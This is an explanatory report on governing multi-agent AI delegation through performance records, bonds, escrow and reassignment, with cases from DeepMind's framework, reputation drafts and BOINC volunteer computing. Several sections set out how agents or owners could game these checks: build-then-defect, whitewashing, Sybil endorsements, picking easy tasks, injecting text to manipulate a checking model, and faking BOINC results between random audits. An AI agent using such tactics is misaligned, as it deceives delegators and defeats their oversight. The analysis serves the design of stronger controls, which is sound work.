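# Performance Tracking and Reassignment of Work as Governance for Multi-Agent AI Systems

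## What performance tracking, bonds and reassignment are meant to do

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes these steps as a cycle. The model plans how to make progress, acts through tools such as a web browser, file store or code interpreter, observes the outcome, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished.

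Agents can also hand work to other agents. The delegator hands over a task and is responsible for the result, and the delegatee receives the task. Either may be a person or a machine. Commercial coding assistants already work this way: a lead agent splits a programming job and starts worker agents on the parts. Other uses were still rare in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups. They had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect different agents across several business functions. Governance is harder when an agent hires unknown agents that belong to strangers.

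An employer can dismiss or sue a person who does bad work. The same report points out that these deterrents do not carry over to agents, because whoever runs an agent can delete it and start another. One proposed substitute, borrowed from markets, is to record how each agent performs, require it to deposit money that it can lose, and move work away from agents that fail. This is attractive partly because nobody has to look inside the model or know why it behaves as it does.

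### The loop

Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs summaries of a thousand supplier contracts. It checks the candidates' records and assigns the batch to one candidate, the delegatee. The delegatee deposits a bond, or stake, and the company places the payment in escrow, where a third party or a program holds it until the company accepts the work. When the summaries arrive, the purchasing agent verifies them, perhaps by having a second model compare a sample with the originals, and adds the result to the delegatee's record. If the work is good, the escrow program releases the payment and the bond. If it is bad, the program takes part or all of the bond, a penalty called slashing. The company then gives the failed batch, or next month's batch, to another delegatee, which is called re-delegation.

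The shared record, or a score computed from it, is the delegatee's reputation. Trust is narrower: it is one delegator's belief that this delegatee will do this task as asked. A delegator may reasonably decline to trust a delegatee that has a strong reputation with a job unlike any in its record. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction and combines all of these steps into one framework.

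Errors in verification affect every later step. If the purchasing agent accepts a bad summary, the delegatee's record improves, the escrow program pays it, its bond is returned in full, and it probably gets the next batch too. This matters less in software, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, than in law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the result.

### Selection and discipline

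The loop is meant to provide selection, which means finding delegatees that are able to do the work, and discipline, which means making it unprofitable for a delegatee to do worse work than it promised. A mechanism can be good at selection and still fail completely at discipline.

If one agent summarises 95% of contracts correctly and another 80%, their records after a hundred accurately checked contracts each will almost always rank them correctly. A delegator that had split its work evenly between them can then send everything to the better agent, raising the share it gets right from 87.5% to 95%. This selection works even if the agents don't know that anyone keeps a record. It requires only that the record is accurate and that each agent's ability stays roughly the same from one job to the next.

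Suppose the owner of the better agent notices that a cheaper model produces summaries that look just as good but are wrong more often. The agent's record still describes its past work accurately, but it no longer reliably predicts the next job, because the owner can replace the model. Whether the owner does so depends on what the switch saves and what it risks. Slashing a bond takes money from whoever funded the deposit, but that loss does not make a language model with fixed weights more careful. If discipline works on AI agents at all, much of it has to work through their owners, who choose the model, the instructions and how much checking to pay for.

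One familiar way to exploit a performance record is build-then-defect, in which a delegatee behaves well until its record is good and then abuses the trust that the record brings. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore treats reputation as a kind of capital that its holder can either keep and earn from or use up in one profitable betrayal. A better reputation attracts more valuable work, so the delegatee has more to lose if its record is ruined and more to gain by exploiting it.

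Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Even if the old record is accurate and delegators who check it avoid the old identity, the party behind it escapes the consequences.

Sybil identities are many accounts that one party secretly controls. They damage selection by corrupting the record it relies on. In an example from Reid and colleagues, one agent registers four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth, which then looks like a widely endorsed supplier to outsiders. Such identities are easy to create. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly ninety each. Running ninety agents doesn't prove fraud, but a reputation system that counts endorsements cannot distinguish ninety customers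 from one customer with ninety agents.

### When cheating does not pay

A short inequality gives the condition for discipline. Let *g* be what a delegatee gains by cheating on a job, for instance the money it saves by running a cheaper model. Let *p* be the chance that the delegator detects the cheating, *B* the bond that the delegatee then loses, and *V* the value of the future business that it loses with its good name. The cheat keeps *g* whether or not anyone notices. For a delegatee that cares only about its average profit, cheating does not pay when

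*p*(*B* + *V*) > *g*.

Suppose an agent can gain $100 by cheating, has a one in four chance of being detected, and would then lose future business worth $150. With no bond, its expected loss is only $37.50, so cheating is worthwhile. To deter it, *B* + *V* must exceed $400, so the bond must exceed $250. Better checking can replace much of that bond, because if the delegator detects half of all cheating, the required bond drops from $250 to $50.

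Whitewashing reduces *V*. Suppose that a new identity costs $1 and that customers treat a newcomer as well as they treated the old identity. A caught cheat then loses only about $1 of future value, because it can return for that price, and the bond has to exceed $399. The record adds almost nothing to deterrence, even if every entry is accurate. Customers can restore some of *V* by giving newcomers little work until they have proved themselves, though this also burdens honest newcomers. Gatta and colleagues accordingly count the slow rebuilding of demand, along with the fee for a new identity, as part of what a cheat loses.

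*AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for dividing the revenue from AI-generated images among contributors, and derives a closely related condition for the computers that run the jobs. The system audits jobs at random. When a job fails, it slashes a share of the stake and lowers a reputation score on which future earnings depend. The main difference is that detected cheating also forfeits the payment for the job, which escrow makes possible. If the job in the example above pays $120 and the delegator can withhold it, the required bond falls from $250 to $130.

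They also claim that even a small stake removes a computer owner's incentive to cheat, once the future loss is at least as large as what cheating saves. This does not follow from their inequality when audits are rare. If cheating saves half the payment, the future loss is the same amount, and audits catch one cheat in ten, then the stake must exceed three and a half times the payment to remove the incentive.

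The simple condition also leaves out honest mistakes by the checker. Suppose the delegator wrongly rejects 5% of good work and slashes the bond each time. Only the difference between 25% and 5% then counts as a deterrent, so the bond in the first example has to rise from $250 to $350. An honest delegatee would lose an average of $25 per job through no fault of its own, and may take work elsewhere.

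A bond also has to grow with the amount of work it covers. A delegatee that cheats on five jobs at once gains $500. With a one-in-four chance of detection on each job, it has about a 76% chance of being caught at least once. If it can lose only a single $250 bond and the same $150 of future business, its expected loss is about $305, which is less than its gain.

### What a second attempt is worth

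Re-delegation can raise reliability even if nobody cheats and nobody posts a bond. Suppose delegatees succeed on 80% of tasks, checks catch 90% of failures and never reject good work, and the delegator allows one retry with a different delegatee. Out of 100 tasks, the first delegatee gets 80 right. Of its 20 failures, the checks catch 18 and miss 2. The 18 go to the second delegatee, which gets 14.4 right and fails on 3.6, and the checks catch about 3.2 of those failures. In the end, 94.4% of tasks are correct, 2.4% are wrong but accepted, and 3.2% are known failures.

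This assumes that the second delegatee is as likely to succeed on the tasks the first one failed as on any others. If it fails on exactly the same tasks, retrying leaves the correct share at 80%.

| Outcome | No retry | Retry, unrelated failures | Retry, identical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 94.4% | 80% |
| Wrong but accepted | 2% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Known failure | 18% | 3.2% | 16.2% |
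| Share of accepted work that is correct | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.5% |

The bottom row is easy to overlook. A retry under good conditions gets more tasks finished, but the work that the delegator accepts is no more dependable than before, because that depends on the delegatees' success rate and on the checks. When the failures coincide, accepted work gets slightly worse, since each hopeless task has a second chance to slip past the checker. (The last column supposes that the second check, too, catches nine failures in ten.)

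Language models fall between these two columns, probably not close to the favourable one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often models fail on the same tasks.

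Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure something closer to what a delegator needs to know, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer. They express this as a share of the cases in which at least one model is wrong and correct it for chance, so that zero is chance and one is the maximum. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, differences in the meaning of two models' answers to open-ended prompts barely predicted which pairs shared the fewest failures. Differences in how the text was put together, estimated by compressing it with an ordinary file-compression program, predicted this better. Excess shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs most similar in this respect and 0.086 among the least similar. Choosing a second delegatee that differs from the first in this way might therefore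 remove about half of the excess, though the association was modest and the experiment only covered models answering test questions without tools.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts, so the comparison is loose.

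Shared errors weaken the checks too. Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or family, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A delegator that checks a model's work with a closely related model should not count on catching 90% of failures.

### What a working system has to show

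No large deployment of AI agents is known to have tested performance tracking, bonds and reassignment together. The evidence is piecemeal and comes from volunteer computing and human suppliers as well as AI. This report uses four questions to compare the evidence from these sources.

A performance record has to accurately reflect the quality of the work, including on hard tasks, and resist attempts to inflate it. Reid and colleagues say that reputation systems among agents must resist Sybil identities and reward the reporting of bad experiences. As of August 2026, they knew of no deployed system that did both.

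A rule that permits slashing a bond is weak evidence that the penalty is real. Stronger evidence comes from whether anyone has lost a bond for bad work, how large the bond was compared with the gain from cheating, and whether the party that lost it could return the next day under another name.

Performance tracking does not always lead a system to reassign work. Some systems compute scores but don't use them to assign tasks. Others send so much work to the top-scoring agent that no other agent can build a track record, which leaves the delegator without a proven replacement when that agent fails.

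An experiment with agents whose behaviour stays fixed can demonstrate only selection. It can demonstrate discipline, where reliability rises as delegatees adapt, only if the delegatees or their owners know the rules and are free to change what they do, and if someone measures the quality of the work separately from the score they are trying to raise.

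## Google DeepMind's proposal for delegation between AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues published Google DeepMind's delegation framework in February 2026. They report no experiment, simulation or deployment, so the paper can show how the parts might fit together but not whether they make agents reliable. *AESP* (2026) describes software that implements several of the framework's requirements, including automatic policy checks and a queue for human review.

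The framework is meant for open markets where people and AI agents hire one another, often as strangers. Short, routine, low-stakes jobs are better done without most of it, because negotiating and checking would cost more than the work is worth.

### Splitting a job until someone can check it

The process starts with contract-first decomposition, a rule that a delegator should hand over a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part can be checked with an available method, such as an automated software test or a formal proof. For example, a purchasing agent that cannot judge a risk assessment of a supplier contract could instead ask for the contract's expiry date, notice period and liability cap, and compare each answer with the original text. The delegator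 may draft several ways to split the job, find out what each would cost on the market, and keep the rejected plans in case the chosen one fails. It may also assign some parts to people.

A job split into parts still has to be judged as a whole. Suppose a job has ten parts, each accepted part is correct 98% of the time, and errors are unrelated. All ten parts are then correct only about 82% of the time. Checking parts separately can also miss qualities of the whole. For example, you can't tell from three correctly extracted clauses whether the contract is a good one. For work that resists checking, such as open-ended research, Tomašev and colleagues fall back on highly trusted delegatees or expensive oversight. Reputation therefore matters most for work that is hard to check, but weak checks also make the record of that work the least accurate.

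Delegators then advertise each part of the task. The proposal describes central registries of agents as unlikely to scale and recommends market hubs instead, where agents submit competing bids and present digital certificates of their skills. The delegator and delegatee set their terms in a smart contract, a program that carries them out automatically on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single party controls). The contract specifies the required performance, the method of verification and the penalties. It should also protect the delegatee by providing compensation for cancelled work and allowing renegotiation after unforeseen events.

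In a sample bid from the paper, an agent offers to do a job for five dollars in five minutes, with a "reputation bond" of fifty cents. At the one-in-four detection rate used earlier, that bond alone would deter the agent from cheating only if it stood to gain less than 12.5 cents. The figures only illustrate a message format, but the paper gives no rule for setting a larger bond.

The parties also agree on monitoring before work starts. A delegator may check only the final result, or follow the process through progress reports, intermediate files and resource use. If the data are confidential, the delegatee can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a specified computation ran correctly but does not reveal the data. Such a proof cannot show that a language model's summary is good. A model's written reasoning is also limited as evidence, because it does not always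 match the process that produced the answer.

Existing protocols support only parts of the proposal. Tomašev and colleagues note that under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, a delegator accepts a task once it is marked as completed, without further verification. AP2, a protocol for agent payments, can cap what an agent spends but has no escrow and no way to recover payments.

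### When work moves to another agent

Re-delegation can be triggered externally, when the delegator changes or cancels the task, a tool or dataset becomes unavailable or too expensive, a more urgent task needs the resources, or a security system flags something the delegatee is doing. It can also be triggered internally, when the delegatee falls behind the agreed speed, exceeds its budget, delivers an intermediate result that fails a check, or stops responding.

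A performance record should distinguish between these causes of reassignment. A system that counts every reassignment as a failure would penalize an agent that lost a job only because a database went offline.

After a trigger, the delegator diagnoses the cause and decides how quickly to act. It can adjust the delegatee's settings, give one sub-task to another delegatee, divide the whole job again, or pass the problem up to its own delegator or a human. How much of this can happen automatically depends on whether the task's effects are reversible. The system may reassign a failed draft summary without asking anyone, but if a high-stakes task with irreversible effects fails, it must stop the task at once or call a human.

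The rule leaves a gap for minor actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a routine email to the wrong supplier. Stopping a task also cannot reverse a payment that has already gone out. A safeguard before the action is more useful in these cases, and the framework requires agents to obtain explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

A central coordinator can reassign work with every task in view, but it can become a bottleneck and a single point of failure. The alternative is to auction the work again. The agent that defaulted may have to pay the difference in price. If it agreed to do a job for $100 and the replacement charges $130, it would owe $30.

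This penalty covers the extra cost of replacement but not the harm from delay, and it can discourage an agent from admitting that it is stuck. In this example, admitting failure costs the agent $30. If the delegator catches bad work one time in four, an agent that submits bad work collects $100 three times out of four and pays $30 otherwise, for an average gain of $67.50 before any loss of a bond or future business. The re-auction penalty therefore needs good verification and a bond larger than the cost of an honest default.

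A contract can also name a backup agent. If the first agent misses a deadline for proving its progress, the program transfers the task and its payment to the backup. A shared format for saving partial work would let the backup continue from the last checkpoint. The backup should run on a different model where possible, because related models tend to make the same errors.

Reassignment may cause two barely qualified agents to pass a task back and forth, or one failure may set off a cascade of new auctions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest three remedies: a cooldown period before agents can bid again, damped reputation updates so that one result changes an agent's score only slightly, and fees that rise with frequent re-delegation. They give no values for these settings. A long cooldown also delays recovery, and a rising fee may lead a delegator to keep a failing agent.

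### Reputation and the freedom it brings

The framework includes three forms of reputation. A performance ledger lists each completed task, the resources it used, whether the agent met its deadlines and constraints, and how the delegator judged the result. Nobody can change an entry later, so false entries also remain. A web of trust replaces a single score with a portfolio of signed credentials from other agents or organisations that vouch for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. Behavioural scores rate how an agent works, including how clearly it explains itself and whether it follows safety rules. These scores might reveal a dangerous method behind a good result, but a model might also score well by giving plausible explanations that don't match what it did.

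An agent's reputation determines how much freedom it gets, which the paper calls graduated authority. Agents with a poor reputation face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of their transactions, while those with a good reputation work with little intervention.

For routine work, an agent that scores above a threshold can get standing access to data and tools. In fields such as healthcare, it gets access only for the duration of a task, and sometimes only after a human approves. If an agent's score drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, an automatic "circuit breaker" cancels its active permissions throughout the delegation chain.

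Damping the score updates delays the circuit breaker. Suppose an agent has a score of 0.95, loses its permissions below 0.80, and then fails every job. If each new result makes up 10% of the score, the agent loses its permissions after two failures, but if damping reduces that weight to 2%, it takes nine. With fast updates, however, a delegator could shut out a competitor almost immediately by filing false complaints. One way to address both problems would be to let serious, independently confirmed failures bypass the damping.

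An objection to relying on reputation alone is that even a score that updates quickly responds only to harm that has already happened. An agent with unlimited access to a company's account can empty it before its score changes, and lowering the score afterwards doesn't return the money. Preventing such losses would also require hard limits on what agents can do.

The DeepMind framework mostly reflects this point. A delegatee that hires another agent may pass on only the permissions needed for the sub-task, such as the right to read one folder but not change it. Yet graduated authority relaxes the limits for agents with the best records, which is what build-then-defect exploits. A limit's strength also depends on who enforces it. A $500 spending cap is firm if the delegator's bank blocks larger payments, but it relies largely on the good faith of the delegatee's owner if the only barrier is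 software that the owner controls.

### Escrow, disputes and attacks

While the smart contract holds the bond and the payment, the delegator can verify the result directly, hire an auditor, ask for a cryptographic proof, or have several agents judge the work, with rewards for those who agree with the majority. Relying on the majority is risky when the judges are language models that make the same errors.

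The contract treats the task as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a fixed period and posts a bond matching the delegatee's. If an automatic procedure cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract then releases or slashes the money. The matching bond discourages frivolous complaints, but bad work on small jobs may go unchallenged because few delegators would pay for expert arbitration over a five-dollar summary.

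If someone discovers an error after the period has ended, the delegatee's reputation still falls. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to give responsible agents a reason to fix old mistakes. The loss of reputation has little effect on an agent whose owner can abandon its identity, because the bond is no longer in escrow by then.

The paper describes many possible attacks. Delegatees may steal data, plant hidden flaws in otherwise good work, or insert text that manipulates the AI model checking it. Delegators may extract a delegatee's private instructions or report false failures to damage a rival. Groups may collude or create fake (Sybil) identities. The paper proposes defences including protected hardware, minimal permissions, signed messages and the power to revoke a malicious agent's credentials. Requiring a small bond with each bid would make mass bidding by fake identities more expensive.

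The list omits whitewashing and build-then-defect. Signing every message ties it to an identity, but the proposal does not explain what would stop an owner from getting a new identity after the old one loses its reputation.

### When A hires B and B hires C

Suppose A, the purchasing agent, hires B to summarise its contracts, and B hires C to translate the German ones. A has no agreement with C, and B may have reason to keep its supplier private. Under the framework, B monitors C and sends A a signed report on C's work. The paper's example report gives a quality score of 0.87 and the amount of computing used. When B delivers the work, it also passes along C's signed attestation, and A checks B's own work and whether B verified C's work properly.

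Liability follows the chain of contracts, so if a mistranslation by C costs A money, A claims from B, and B claims from C. B therefore has a good reason to check C's translation before using it, provided that B or its owner has enough money to cover a claim. For long chains, the proposal adds "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for renewed authority.

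B's signature shows that B sent the report and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that C's work deserved a 0.87. B is paid when A accepts the finished job, so once B has used the translation, it has little to gain from reporting a low score. The framework proposes that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. A then relies on the certifier and on B following the certified procedure for this job.

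*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) supports the concern. It proposes linking each signed task record to the one before it, because an outsider cannot reconstruct the delegation chain from separate signatures. An auditor with access to all the links could then look for attacks that no single agent can see.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested how permissions pass through a synthetic healthcare reimbursement process with four parties. Their prototype rejected 14 of 15 adversarial conditions. In a separate experiment, an authorised intermediary that held a shared secret key could change the permissions it passed on and still generate valid evidence for the changed version. If every agent signed with its own key, the intermediary could not rewrite another agent's statement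 undetected, but it could still make a false statement of its own.

Information also gets lost as a task passes down the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a lead agent summarises the user's request and gives the next agent only part of it. C may then do exactly what B asked and still not do what A wanted, and B can report honestly on C without noticing the problem. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, concludes that there is no complete method for proving that every agent in such a chain ran the right software with the right authority.

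### Taking only easy tasks

Tomašev and colleagues concede that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest that context-specific credentials could solve this problem, because a delegator would look for evidence of the skill it needs and ignore the overall score.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) develops a similar idea in more detail, also without an experiment. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for every type of task, and results count for more when they are recent and rigorously checked. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. Another has done far less debugging but has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. For a new security audit, a single overall score would probably favour the first agent,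 while separate cards favour the second because its experience is relevant and carefully checked.

This solves the problem when easy and hard tasks fall into different categories. It doesn't solve it when they share one. Consider two agents that both summarise contracts:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy contracts | 98% | 99% |
| Success on hard contracts | 60% | 80% |
| Share of its jobs that are easy | 95% | 50% |
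| Overall success rate | 96.1% | 89.5% |

X has the better card even though Y is better at both kinds of contract. A delegator that relies on the cards to assign a hard contract will choose X, which lowers the chance of success from 80% to 60%.

Separate cards for easy and hard contracts would correct the ranking, but every split leaves fewer audits on each card. An 85% success rate over 30 audits has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With ten audits at each of three difficulty levels, the margin for the same rate grows to about 22 points. Somebody also has to label each job's difficulty before the result is known, or agents will have a reason to call failed jobs hard and successful ones normal.

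The bidding system makes the problem worse because it lets agents choose their own work. A delegator could counter this by assigning some jobs at random, or by awarding a credential only to agents that have accepted a minimum share of hard cases. Both measures would limit agents' freedom to bid, which the market depends on.

Credentials must also come from someone other than the agent they describe. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten delegatees, three of which exaggerated their quality. Average quality was 0.55 when each task went to the delegatee with the highest self-reported score, 0.68 when delegatees were chosen at random, and 0.95 when they were chosen by true quality. But self-reported scores did worse than random choice in only 10 of 36 variations of the simulation, mainly when exaggeration was common and large.

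Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks with three versions of Claude, one of which was told to give very short answers and claimed the highest quality. Selecting a model by its self-reported quality gave an average score of 8.90 out of 10. Selecting at random and selecting by verified quality both averaged 9.30, so verification did not beat chance in this small test. One of the competing models also served as the judge. In the simulation, the router was given each agent's true quality, so the simulation did not address the harder problem of producing a reliable credential.

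### The Agent Quality Graph

*Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) specifies how to turn delegation records into a score. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Hori submitted it as an individual, and as of July 2026 no working group had adopted it. It was due to expire on 2 November unless renewed.

Each record names the delegator and delegatee and gives the outcome, with optional details such as the task category. A success counts as 1, a partial success as 0.5, a timeout as −0.2 and a failure as −0.5. The weight of a record halves every 90 days. The total for each pair of agents becomes the strength of the link between them, and the score then follows the idea behind PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more:

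Score(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ Score(*j*) × *w*(*j*→*i*)/*k*(*j*)

Here *N* is the number of agents, *d* is 0.85, and the sum runs over all agents *j* that delegate to agent *i*. The term *w*(*j*→*i*) is the normalised strength of the link, and *k*(*j*) is the number of agents that *j* delegates to.

The outcome weights reward volume. An agent gains on average from every extra job as long as it succeeds more than a third of the time. With equally recent records from one delegator, 1,000 jobs at a 40% success rate produce the same link strength as 100 jobs without a failure, because the 400 successes add 400 and the 600 failures subtract only 300. The record also has no field for a job's value or difficulty. If an agent with 100 recent successes then betrays its delegator on ten valuable jobs, its link strength falls only from 100 to 95. An agent can also build link strength by choosing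 easy jobs within each category.

The final step rescales all scores so that the best agent gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A score of 0.87 therefore describes an agent's position relative to the others and does not mean that it completes 87% of its tasks.

Four rules are meant to stop agents from gaming their scores. New agents have no score until established agents delegate to them. The system discounts links within a group whose members work only for one another and report only successes. Scores decline without new work, and records signed by both parties count more than records signed by one. The system also publishes no score until an agent has ten records.

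These rules are easy to get around as written. A colluding group can accept one outside job or record one failure, and its members will sign each other's records. The formula also gives every account a small base score, which the account can pass on. Suppose a market has 1,000 real agents and 1,000 fake accounts that all delegate only to one favoured agent. If each of these links has a normalised strength of 1, the favoured agent receives more than 100 times the average score. The rule for new agents would prevent this only if the system excluded the fakes from the calculation itself. The draft does not specify whether it does, or what makes an agent "established". *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found this kind of manipulation in practice, with Sybil (fake-account) feedback inflating scores in the open ERC-8004 registries.

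### Minimal Oversight

In *Minimal Oversight*, Azevedo (2026) asks how much autonomy an agent's demonstrated competence justifies. He points out that the DeepMind framework contains no formal bounds, and tries to supply some.

Azevedo's most useful distinction is between an agent's success rate before anyone corrects its work and the success rate of the work delivered to the customer. If an agent gets a share *s* of its work right and a reviewer fixes a share *c* of its errors, the delivered success rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*. In his example, the agent's recorded success rate is 66.7% and the reviewer fixes 70% of its errors, so 90% of the delivered work is correct. A delegator that sees only the 90% will give the agent too much freedom, a problem Azevedo calls masking.

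The same thing can happen when A hires B and B hires C. If B corrects C's translations before scoring them, the record A sees of C's work partly reflects B's corrections. If A later hires C directly, it may get much worse work than the record suggests. Recording results both before and after correction would fix this, though someone would have to check a sample of the raw work.

Part of the gap in the example arises because the model gradually discounts past results towards zero, which lowers the agent's recorded success rate below its true rate of 80%. The delivered work would be 94% correct, which is 17.5% higher than the true rate, whereas Azevedo puts the exaggeration at 35%.

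The model can also show when delegation won't work. If an agent gets 55% of its tasks right, a reviewer catches 65% of errors and the customer needs 80% correct, the reviewer has to examine at least 85% of the output. Reviewing all of it could raise accuracy only to about 84%, so a customer that needs 90% must find a better agent or reviewer, or split the task differently.

Azevedo's answer on autonomy itself is less satisfactory, because he assumes that the maximum freedom an agent may receive never falls as its measured competence rises, but does not derive how quickly it should rise. He then calculates how to spread supervised work across task types, within that limit, at the lowest oversight cost. Each type's share is proportional to *s*√(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the agent's success rate, and the share is largest when *s* is 75%. A task type with a 99% success rate gets less than a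 third of that share. This is because the cost formula assigns supervised work a higher cost as success approaches 100%, on the reasoning that review then rarely finds errors. The formula may be sensible for allocating reviewers' time but would be a strange basis for deciding how far to trust an agent.

He also estimates how long a system can run before a human has to step in by dividing its quality margin by the rate at which quality declines. For a reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items, the margin is 0.064 and quality declines by 0.012 per period, so the estimate is about 5.3 periods.

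The other tests are simulations built on the same assumptions as the theory. In one, a policy that relied on corrected results granted 36% too much authority. The simulated agents never adapt to the reviewer, and the reviewer's ability to catch errors stays fixed, so the results don't cover agents that work carefully only on tasks they expect to be measured.

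## How volunteer computing scores unreliable computers and reissues their jobs

Volunteer computing spreads large scientific calculations across home computers and phones lent by members of the public. Its best-known project, SETI@home, began in 1999 and searched radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. According to *SETI@home* (2025), the team first wrote its own software for distributing jobs, then moved in 2005 to BOINC, a shared platform developed at the University of California, Berkeley. A BOINC project's server is the delegator, and each volunteer's computer, called a host, is a delegatee.

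Volunteers' computers are anonymous and come and go without notice, and some return wrong answers because their hardware is faulty or their owners cheat. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices across roughly 30 projects that together ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second. A large project that gets about one petaflop from volunteers costs around $100,000 a year to run, while Anderson estimated that renting the same capacity from Amazon would cost $42 million. Such a project can run every job twice and still save most of the money, which a company that pays AI agents by the task could not do.

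### The life of a job

The server typically sends copies of a job to two unrelated hosts and sets a deadline, often a few weeks away if the work isn't urgent. If the two outputs agree, the server accepts one as the correct result. This agreement is called a quorum.

Suppose host A returns an answer but the owner of host B has uninstalled BOINC. When B's deadline passes, the server creates another copy of the job and sends it to host C. If C's answer matches A's, the job is finished. If not, the server sends a copy to a fourth host, and so on until a majority of the answers match. If a host returns its answer late, the server compares it with the accepted one and still gives the volunteer credit if they match. The server also creates a new copy when a host reports that the program crashed.

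The server abandons a job if too many copies crash, or if many hosts finish it but never agree on a result, since the fault then probably lies in the job itself. Hardware faults on different volunteers' computers are mostly unrelated to each other, so a second attempt comes close to the favourable case in the earlier retry example.

Two correct answers may differ in their last decimal places because processors and mathematical libraries round differently. A project can supply a program that accepts differences within a set tolerance. In some physical simulations, however, these differences grow until the final results no longer resemble each other, so BOINC can restrict all copies of a job to hosts that compute identically. This makes the answers comparable, but the hosts are also more likely to share a fault. A quorum also cannot detect a bug in the scientific program, because every host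 that runs it may return the same wrong answer.

### Checking a host less as its record grows

Running every job twice cuts a project's capacity at least in half. BOINC reduces this loss through adaptive replication, which mostly stops duplicating the work of hosts that have a run of valid results. For each combination of host and program version, the server counts the consecutive results, *N*, that matched another host's. Anderson separates the counts by program version because a computer may be reliable on its main processor but not on its graphics card.

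The exact rule is in *sched_send.cpp*, a BOINC server file archived by Debian. The server counts each host's consecutive valid results, *N*. While *N* is below a threshold, the server duplicates every job it sends to the host. Above the threshold, it duplicates each job with probability 1/*N*. An invalid result resets *N* to zero.

A MilkyWay@home volunteer who replied to computezrmle (2023) in *N-Body tune initial replication value* puts the threshold at about ten. With that value, the server checks all of a new host's first ten jobs, then one in ten. Because only checked jobs raise *N*, the host needs ten more jobs on average to raise it to 11, then eleven more to raise it to 12. The table follows one host, and its last column gives the average number of false results the project accepts if the owner starts faking every result at that point.

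| Valid results in a row (*N*) | Chance of a check on the next job | Honest jobs needed to get there | False results accepted before a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 5% | 155 | 19 |
| 50 | 2% | 1,190 | 49 |
| 100 | 1% | 4,915 | 99 |

For an honest host, the project has run about 100 second copies across 4,915 jobs by *N* = 100, an overhead of 2%. This agrees with Anderson's statement that adaptive replication reduces the computing required from a factor of two to nearly one.

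A cheat gains much more per job from a short run of honest work than from a long one, where getting 99 false results accepted takes almost 5,000 honest jobs. Suppose an owner does ten honest jobs, fakes every job until a check catches one, and then starts over. On average, each cycle takes 20 jobs and the project accepts nine fakes, which is 45% of the host's work. Anderson says that adaptive replication can keep the error rate low even when some volunteers are malicious. This may be true for a project with few cheats, but the rule does little to limit a single determined one. A higher threshold would help, as would tests that don't need a second host, such as checking that a physical simulation conserves energy.

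The penalty is also light. A host caught cheating loses the credit for one job and goes back to having every job checked, but it still earns normal credit for honest work during that period. Opening a new account to escape a bad record, known as whitewashing, brings no advantage because BOINC gives new hosts no trust and checks them the same way. This is practical because checking a newcomer's first ten jobs requires only ten extra copies.

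Random checks deter cheating only if the owner can't predict them. If a job's name or web page reveals that a second copy exists, the owner can compute that job honestly and fake the others. Another weakness in the Debian file is that the server appears to make its random choice only once per request for work, so it duplicates either all or none of the jobs for the same program in its reply. A host with *N* = 100 that requests 50 jobs and fakes all of them has a 99% chance of escaping any check. If the server chose separately for each job, that chance would be about 61%.

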